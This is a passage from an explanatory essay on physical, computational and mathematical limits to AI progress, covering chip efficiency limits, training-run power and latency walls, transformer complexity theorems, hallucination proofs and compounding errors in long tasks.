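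They then drew values from these ranges at random, many times over, and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 made by NVIDIA, manages about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit works out at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of about five, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising. (They print Landauer's bound at room temperature as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip hardly matters beside ranges this wide.)

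The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, they would reach the estimated limit, a 207-fold improvement, in about 21 years, or the early 2040s if we count from the H100's launch in 2022. This limit applies to the current way of building chips, since the estimate leaves out reversible, analogue and optical computing and chips that calculate inside their memory.

Training large models with 4-bit numbers was still a proposal when Ho and colleagues wrote. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* now reports that a model with 405 billion parameters trains 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit arithmetic as with 8-bit. This is NVIDIA's figure for its own product, but it is close to the twofold gain one would expect from hardware that doubles its speed each time the number of bits halves.

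### What a gigawatt buys

Suppose a site uses 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, for 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the site uses 8.64 × 10¹⁵ joules. Suppose also that all the power goes to H100s, which would be about 1.4 million of them, and that they achieve 20% of their maximum arithmetic speed, a typical utilisation for a large training run. The number of operations is

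8.64 × 10¹⁵ × 1.4 × 10¹² × 0.2 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷

A real site would achieve less, because cooling and networking also take power. To compare this with Landauer's bound, we need to know how many bits an operation erases. The lean circuit uses 30 switches for a 4-bit operation. If a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as many and each switch erases one bit, the operation erases 480 bits.

| Efficiency | 16-bit operations per joule | Operations in 100 days at 1 GW | Compared with the first row |
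|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 20% utilisation | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 1 |
| H100 at full speed | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 5 |
| Central chip limit of Ho and colleagues | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | about 1,000 |
| Landauer's bound | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10³³ | about 2.6 million |

Hydrogen rocket engines already reach about three-quarters of their theoretical exhaust speed, while an H100 at full speed reaches about 0.5% of the estimated limit for its kind of chip. Chemical rockets have little left to gain from their fuel, but chips have room to improve if designers can find affordable ways to do it.

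### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

Training is harder to speed up than many large calculations because so much of it has to happen in order. The software has to finish adjusting the parameters after one batch of tokens before it starts the next. Within each batch, it works through the layers one at a time, forwards and then backwards. Extra chips can share the work of a layer, but they cannot start on it until the previous layer is finished.

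Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run can get if it has to finish in three months. They assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers, each of which needs four multiplications in sequence for every batch. However many chips share a multiplication, it takes at least 9 microseconds, partly because the chips need time to start and finish and partly because they have to exchange messages. A batch therefore takes at least

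4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such batches. At 4 million tokens each, the model sees about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which allows 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, hundreds of times as many as PaLM's 540 billion. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is

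6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Spending more money cannot overcome this limit as long as the assumptions hold, but changing the assumptions can shift it a lot. The largest possible training run grows with the square of the time allowed, so allowing six months instead of three would quadruple it. Cutting the delays tenfold would make it a hundred times larger, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that is about the biggest cut that anything like present technology could achieve.

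With H100s, training starts to become less efficient well before the wall, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An H100 can do around 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it stays busy only when it works on large blocks of numbers. Spreading a model over more chips makes each chip's block smaller, so the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Faster links between servers, already on sale in 2024, would delay this slowdown until about 10³⁰ FLOP.

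The largest uncertainty is the batch size. Bigger batches mean fewer training steps, but beyond some size the extra tokens stop improving each adjustment to the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful size grows slowly as models improve. If it grows as fast as researchers at DeepSeek have reported, the slowdown begins at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this scenario "rather optimistic", but the limit is still much less fixed than the speed of light, because one poorly measured fact about training can move it by five orders of magnitude.

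Engineers have since built more detailed models of these bottlenecks. *MLSYSIM* (2026) separates the capacity of a network's wiring from the load that a training method's messages put on it, since a designer can change one without the other. It treats reading text from storage as a negligible problem, because a language model in training reads less than a megabyte per second. The congestion comes from the numbers that the chips pass to each other and to their own memories.

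### Power and chips until about 2030

The gigawatt example suggests that power will limit training runs long before latency does. At the same efficiency and utilisation, a 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 8 gigawatts. A run at the latency wall would need more than 8,000 gigawatts, over twice the world's electricity supply. Training runs could reach that wall only with much more efficient chips.

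Epoch AI compared the constraints in 2024 and also found power to be the tightest. It estimated that the power available by 2030 would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Chip production, limited mainly by the supply of fast memory and of the equipment that packages it with processors, would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Delays in moving data would limit a run to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

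These estimates assume that hardware improves. With H100s at 20% utilisation, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would take more than 80 gigawatts. If chips became four times as efficient, utilisation doubled and the run lasted 200 days, about 5 gigawatts would be enough. That is still a huge amount for one project, but a rich company could plausibly arrange it, especially if it spread the work over several sites.

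The largest training runs had reached about 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2024 and were growing about 4.2-fold a year, by the figures Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used. At that rate they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030. After that, a resource limit would slow growth without stopping it, because training could grow only as fast as companies found more power or got more computing out of each watt.

Money may well limit computing before physics does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a 10³⁰ FLOP run would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Electricity is a small part of the cost for now. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became very cheap, the cost of electricity would set the minimum price of computing.

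### Dettmers and Fu on the end of hardware progress

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that hardware has already run out of meaningful improvements. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that run models with fewer bits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do about everything a human mind can.

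He starts with the difficulty of moving data. To do useful work, a chip has to bring together numbers stored far apart and combine them. Smaller transistors make combining numbers much more efficient, but they help less with moving them, because a large memory takes up space and its far end takes longer to reach. Almost all of a chip's area is now memory. He says a designer could easily fit 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) on one chip, but the memory could never supply data fast enough.

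He then argues that neither better network designs nor better chips will help much. He thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to physically optimal. He says AI chips reached their best performance for the price in about 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as faster memory and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit arithmetic. He also holds that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. If that is right, AI's costs will rise sharply at a time when hardware has stopped getting cheaper.

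He is right about the energy needed to move data. In Ho and colleagues' figures, sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, and fetching one bit from main memory takes over thirty times as much. Their 207-fold limit also accounts mainly for the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, so it is too high if traffic to memory cannot shrink as well.

The claim about one-off features is weaker. Most technologies look like a list of one-off features in hindsight. Engineers could replace the vacuum tube with the transistor only once, for example. Dettmers therefore has to show that no such features are left to find. He has good evidence for precision, since his own experiments compared number formats and found which were best, and 4 bits can be halved only a few more times. But we can infer little from this about other kinds of improvement, including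 ones nobody has thought of yet.

Dan Fu, who leads the work on low-level chip software at the computing company Together AI, replied within about a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that models answering users often use less than 10%. Fu also argues that today's models were trained on older hardware and don't yet show the effect of clusters of over 100,000 of the newest chips. He adds that current models can already help people write fast chip software.

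Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, but no large training run gets near 100%. Some chips are idle because of poor software, which Fu's team can fix. Others are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. The low utilization figure therefore supports either man's argument, depending on why the chips are idle. They resumed the debate in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed the performance still left unused.

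Even if chips stopped improving, better software would double or triple usable computing, 4-bit training would double it again, and larger clusters would add more. Fu therefore seems right that growth in computing has not ended, but neither Fu nor Dettmers has shown whether the remaining gains are enough for AGI.

### How much computing does a capability need?

Suppose C is the most computing anyone will be able to afford and R is the amount AGI requires. Physics rules out AGI only if R is greater than C. Everything Dettmers says about chips concerns C, and so does Fu's reply.

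Rocket engineers can calculate both the delta-v a journey requires and the delta-v a given rocket provides. Nobody knows how much computing speed AGI would require. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts once ran from about 4 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Four H100s at full speed could provide the lower figure, but the higher one would take more than the whole gigawatt site in the example. Because the range is so wide, a hardware limit could be off by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion much.

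R also depends on the method. The compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling for years, so AGI may be infeasible with one training method and feasible with a better one. R is known for some simple tasks. For example, a pocket calculator has enough computing power to play perfect tic-tac-toe. But the brain is the only working example of something that can write a good novel or run a company.

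The brain uses about 20 watts. An H100 uses as much power as 35 brains, and the gigawatt site as much as 50 million. The energy a brain uses in its first thirty years would run the site for 19 seconds. So if a machine cannot match a person, a shortage of energy is a poor explanation.

Landauer's bound gives a rough upper limit on how many bits the brain can erase. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The gigawatt site performs about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 20% utilisation, and each operation takes at least 480 switches, so the site switches some 20 times as many bits per second as the brain could erase. The comparison is crude because a digital machine might need a great many switches to do the work of one event in a brain, and even with enough switches, someone would still have to work out what program to run on them. But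 it makes it hard to argue that human-level intelligence needs more raw computing than physics allows.

Dettmers, by contrast, says that human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman's gut could not supply enough energy for her own brain and her baby's if they were larger. He says that digital computers are close to the same kind of limit. He may be right about the biology, but data centres don't have that constraint on their energy supply, so the boundary he describes is a limit on one way of building intelligence.

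Dettmers also accepts that AI is useful. In January 2026 he told his readers that they would struggle to get a good job without learning to use AI agents.

### Why nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead

Some goals stay out of reach however much computing a system has. Weather forecasts go wrong mainly because forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere. They measure temperature, pressure and wind at a limited number of places, and any small error at the start grows. If the error doubles every τ days, then after t days it is

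δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/τ)

where δ₀ is the error at the start. Once the error reaches some size Δ, the forecast is no better than a guess. This happens after

t = τ log₂(Δ/δ₀)

days. Suppose errors double every two days, which is about right for large weather systems. To gain one more day, forecasters have to make the initial error about 1.4 times smaller. To go from ten days to thirty, they have to make it about 1,000 times smaller, and the next twenty days would take another factor of 1,000.

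The starting precision a forecast needs therefore grows exponentially with its length, just as a rocket's launch mass grows with the speed it must reach. Greater precision also requires many more instruments, since halving the distance between them in all three dimensions takes eight times as many.

In the real atmosphere, reducing errors extends forecasts less than the formula implies. Small disturbances, such as gusts and individual clouds, grow much faster than large ones, so removing smaller and smaller errors adds less and less time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere might therefore have a finite forecasting range that no improvement in measurement could extend. Meteorologists usually estimate this range at two or three weeks.

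An AI system with unlimited computing would face the same limit, because the missing information is about the air and more computing can't supply it. It could still predict that next January will be colder than next July, since averages are far easier to predict than individual days. It could also get around the problem by designing a roof for the stadium, because a limit on forecasting only restricts goals that depend on a forecast.

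### Experiments and waiting

Researchers often need facts that nobody has collected. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an AI trained only on pictures of trees, which would make no progress in quantum physics even with 100 times today's compute. Nobody trains a leading model that way, but someone still has to make new observations to answer questions that existing text and data can't settle.

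A little mathematics shows the minimum. An experiment with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of possible explanations, so n experiments can tell apart at most

2ⁿ

possibilities. Picking one explanation out of a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 such experiments, whoever designs them. What stands out is how small this number is. Human researchers rarely choose experiments that split the possibilities evenly, and they often test ideas one at a time, so a better experimenter could save a great deal of work without breaking any law.

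Waiting is more stubborn. If a trial has to show whether patients are alive after five years, it takes five years. Suppose that a fraction f of a project's time goes on such waiting. Even infinitely fast thinking could speed up the project by at most

1/f

If a drug takes ten years to develop, and four of those years are trials that nobody can speed up, then doing all the other work instantly would still leave four years. That is only 2.5 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it also explains the latency wall in training.

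The fraction f can change, however. Researchers can run trials side by side, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, and a cleverer researcher would presumably find more of these shortcuts. Other fields, such as mathematics and much of programming, involve hardly any waiting.

Some experiments are also very expensive. Dettmers points to particle physics, where experiments on machines that cost billions of dollars have mostly ruled theories out. He suggests that some facts may stay unknown because nobody can gather the resources to discover them. He may be right, in which case a superintelligence wouldn't know them either.

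### How far above human experts the limits lie

People sometimes use these limits to argue that very high intelligence would be of little use, because the world is so unpredictable that a mind far above ours would have to consider exponentially more possibilities for each small gain. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that there are real limits to prediction but points out that this doesn't mean humans are near them. The limits could be just above the level of the best human experts or far beyond it.

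He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from a small amount of evidence, which actions will best achieve a goal. One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was oddly quiet and much hotter than the lieutenant expected. He ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed because the fire was in a basement he didn't know about. At first he attributed his decision to a sixth sense.

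The lieutenant did very well, but he did not work out what was happening. The heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect all pointed to a fire under the floor, and someone who reasoned perfectly from the same evidence might have guessed that there was a basement. Even when experts perform at their best, they may miss conclusions that the evidence supports.

Human skill also varies a lot between fields. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters and chess masters do well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers do badly. Shanteau attributes the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, but a parole officer may wait years to find out.

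If poor feedback is the main reason for the bad results, an AI system that learned from millions of past cases could do much better than people at the same job, but not if the events themselves are mostly unpredictable. Human performance looks the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to judge how much improvement is possible. Chess players also had no good way to measure how much better the game could be played until programs began to beat their world champions.

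Sotala cautiously concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence through better simulation and pattern recognition, and that nobody can rule out this happening within a fairly short time. He does not put a number on the improvement. It probably varies enormously by task, with none in tic-tac-toe, perhaps a few extra days in weather forecasting, and an unknown amount in fields such as medicine and politics.

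## Mathematical proofs about what neural networks cannot do

Researchers have published proofs that neural networks cannot compute certain things, cannot learn others and must make some mistakes. A proof could give critics of language models a stronger argument than a physical law, because no later experiment could overturn it. But a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and some of these proofs assume things that are not true of the systems people use.

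### What a transformer can work out in one pass

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. A thousand-page question therefore takes more work per layer than a ten-word one, but the same number of sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this implies by comparing the transformer with a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts the ones among its input bits and outputs 1 if the count reaches a set value. A single gate can decide a majority vote among any number of voters. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input grows and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

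They proved that a circuit of this kind can imitate any transformer whose numbers have limited precision, meaning that the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Such a transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has to answer straight after reading its input.

That class includes multiplying and sorting. The difficulty comes with problems where each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and somebody reads out a long list of swaps. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time, but most researchers believe that no constant-depth circuit can do this for lists of every length. Such a circuit does exist for four cups or fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal's own examples include planning and working out what follows from a long list of if-then rules.

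The result depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some power of the input's length. Almost everyone in the field expects the conjecture to be true, so this is a minor weakness.

A more important weakness is that the limit applies only to exact answers on large enough inputs, which may have to be very large. In the cup problem, a network could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, doubling the length it covers each time. If each doubling took four layers, a network with 100 layers could double 25 times, enough for about 34 million swaps. Training might never find parameters that do this, but the theorem doesn't rule them out. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for if-then rules, so the limit could matter for much smaller inputs in that problem.

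Merrill and Sabharwal traced the weakness to the transformer's parallel processing. Chips can work on all the tokens of a passage at once, which is the transformer's main practical advantage because it lets developers train on huge amounts of text. Any equally parallel design probably has similar limits, and they suggested that this might be an inherent weakness of scaling. Their proof does not cover a transformer that can read its own earlier output.

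### What chain of thought adds

Language models normally do read their own output. Generating each token in a chain of thought takes another pass through all the layers, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the text. In the cup problem, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap, so it only has to combine the last position with the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much writing intermediate steps helps a transformer. If the input has n tokens and the model writes t more before it answers, it can do whatever a simple computer can do in t steps, but no more than such a computer could do in roughly t² + n² steps.

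| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known example where it helps |
| About n | Anything that takes one pass and a fixed number of memory states, such as the cup problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes in its summary of the field that transformers can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on the length of the chain of thought. Some of these proofs let the precision of the model's numbers grow with the length of the text, but real chips use a fixed number of bits. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that assumes fixed precision and also finds that chain of thought lets a network with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise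 need many layers.

In their 2023 proof, Merrill and Sabharwal chose parameters that make a slightly idealised transformer follow a given program step by step, using the text it generates as memory. This shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. The proof therefore removes one reason to think that language models must fail at long reasoning, without showing that any particular model will succeed.

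Length and memory still limit what a model can do by writing out its working. To tell whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets, it is enough for the model to write a number of tokens that grows with the square of the map's length. For a map of 10,000 tokens, that could mean 100 million tokens of working. Writing them at 100 tokens per second would take almost twelve days, and a model that could process a million tokens at once would have room for only 1% of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large transformer so many times would usually be impractical.

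A model that can run code can find the route in well under a second with a program of about ten lines. Carlini lists finite computational depth among the limits that people might believe in, and he considers it already partly broken by chain of thought. That seems right. The theorem about TC⁰ does limit one method, but developers had already moved to a different method by the time most critics heard of the theorem.

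### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A network may be able to compute something and still have no practical way to learn it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like intelligence in any realistic amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer has to find an algorithm that behaves like a human slightly more often than random guessing would, and doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that this task is still intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow explosively as the situations become more complex. They infer that any AI system built within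 the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that the existing ones are "decoys".

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given sample inputs, each labelled yes or no, the task is to decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable, assuming the usual conjectures about hard problems.

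Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting algorithm on new samples. If the algorithm beat chance, a good program must exist, and if repeated attempts failed, there almost certainly isn't one. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identified the gap in this argument. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, while Dr. Ingenia's samples come from human behaviour. A method might learn human behaviour well but be useless on the other patterns, and then nobody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program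 could produce, which computer scientists have known, at least roughly, since the 1980s.

He also showed that the argument would rule out tasks that computers can already do. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no one can train a computer to recognise those images, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

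Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. The patterns that no learner can learn look quite different. One example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input so thoroughly that the result looks random.

Defenders of the proof could reply that a person with pen and paper can also compute a hash function, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers this kind of reply. If the records include what the person wrote on the paper, the learning problem may become easy. If they omit it, the problem becomes unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. No human observer could do that either, so failing at it would not show that a machine was below human level.

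Dr. Ingenia's target is so low that existing systems seem to reach it. A modern chatbot nearly always produces sentences that a person might have written, whereas random letters almost never form such a sentence. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that today's systems miss even this target and go wrong in exponentially many situations. No finite test can strictly refute them, because the theorem is about what happens as situations grow more complex without end. But to draw that conclusion, they need the theorem to apply to human behaviour, and Guerzhoy objects that they have not shown that it does.

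Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they look for the same small features everywhere in a picture. Perhaps no one will ever find a method whose bias suits everything people do. Neither side's mathematics settles the question, but experiments can test it.

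### Complex systems and the newest impossibility claim

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the case from their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, whether or not the model runs on a computer. They add that human thinking takes place in "non-ergodic" environments, where new kinds of situation keep arising, so even a long record of the past is not a fair sample of the future.

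They reject two common replies. The first relies on universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs, and on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The second is that scores on standard tests are rising. Against this, they argue that some test questions have leaked into the training data, some tests are badly made, and developers tune their models to do well on the tests.

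The universal approximation theorems prove very little here, because they don't guarantee that the approximating network will be small enough to build or that training will find it. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction doesn't guarantee this either.

Their own argument also has a gap, because a machine might match what a person can do without modelling that person. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in Paris a month from now, but their simulations can produce realistic Parisian weather. Similarly, an AI system would not have to predict what a particular accountant will say next to do the accounts. People need only a finite amount of experience to cope with environments that keep changing, and the brain they use is a physical system. An impossibility proof would have to identify something the brain does in such environments that no machine could do.

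### Why false answers are unavoidable, and how often

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for the birthday of first author Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Several researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Ziwei Xu and colleagues published a well-known proof in 2024 that uses a diagonal argument. In its simplest form, the argument starts with a list of every possible model and a list of questions. One then writes an answer key in which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question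 wrong.

The proof is valid, but it applies to every computer program, and its answer key is constructed only to make the models fail. It shows that a model must sometimes make mistakes but does not establish how often, so a system that made one mistake in a trillion ordinary questions would be consistent with the theorem.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove something with more practical weight: a certain kind of model must err often on a certain kind of fact. Their result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had any further training. They begin with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than some set probability. They then prove that

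error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model generates something false, and the misjudgement rate is how often it misclassifies statements as valid or false when half of them are valid and half are false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and one right one, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364.

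The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates as likely with how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave those statements too much probability overall, it could improve its predictions by scaling all their probabilities down, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

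The birthdays of obscure people follow no pattern, so a model can reliably get them right only if they appeared in its training text. To estimate how many are missing from that text, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher sees 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species seen that day. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections for chance, which total only about one percentage point with a billion training examples.

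The figure depends heavily on the kind of fact. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and large models rarely get it wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the theorem allows almost perfect spelling.

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it also doesn't imitate the training text, so its δ is large and the theorem doesn't rule out an error rate of zero. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

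The theorem doesn't explain why released models still guess, because developers train them further before release. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to incentives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday is better than "I don't know" because it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is t, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect

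0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

so it should decline. At 95% it would expect a gain of half a point and should answer.

A model that declines to answer avoids a false answer but still doesn't provide the true one. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't work it out by reasoning and needs access to a register of births. Avoiding errors also limits what a model can say. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. People face a similar choice, since a scientist who never risked being wrong would publish very little.

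The definitions in such theorems don't support the claim that language models cannot discover anything, though critics sometimes use the theorems to argue this. In the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents could contain. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a correct proof of a new theorem.

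### Do small errors doom long tasks?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made a simpler argument in a March 2023 debate at New York University, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token after another. LeCun argued that if each token has some chance of being wrong, and the model cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing correctly shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer.

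Let p be the probability of getting one step right. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. The number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
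| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will probably fail a task of 100 steps, so LeCun's point is serious. But the table can equally support the opposite conclusion. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, which looks like stagnation, yet it makes the achievable task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and uses it to show that the length of tasks a model can complete could keep doubling at a steady pace while the gains per step shrank.

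They then tested real models on a task that requires almost no thought. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The instructions contained the plan and all the knowledge needed, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the experiment, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. With a constant error rate, that would imply an accuracy of about 95% per step, which is clearly lower than its accuracy on the first step, so its accuracy had fallen as the task went on.

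To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier totals were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When some were wrong, accuracy dropped, and the drop grew with the share of mistakes. They call this effect self-conditioning, and making the models bigger did not eliminate it. A model trained to continue a text in the most likely way may continue a text full of errors with another error.

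So the errors are not independent, and in this experiment the results were worse than LeCun's formula predicts. But the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to get the task right instead of just continuing the text. They also note that the models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals.

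In another test, each model received many words at once and had to give the sum in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With one, the longest lists on which models reached 80% accuracy were as follows.

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

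GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps under LeCun's formula. These models are all from 2025, and developers have released better ones since.

The failure at six numbers also shows that the complexity theorems explain little about real models. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle do it in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. The models failed far below any proven limit because training had not given them a good enough method.

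Sinha and colleagues caution that their task, adding numbers, is much simpler than real work, where a plan can change halfway and several plans may be correct. Their scoring also did not account for a model noticing and fixing its mistakes, which is how people manage most long tasks. A programmer who makes an error every hundred lines can still write a working million-line program, because she runs it and corrects what breaks.

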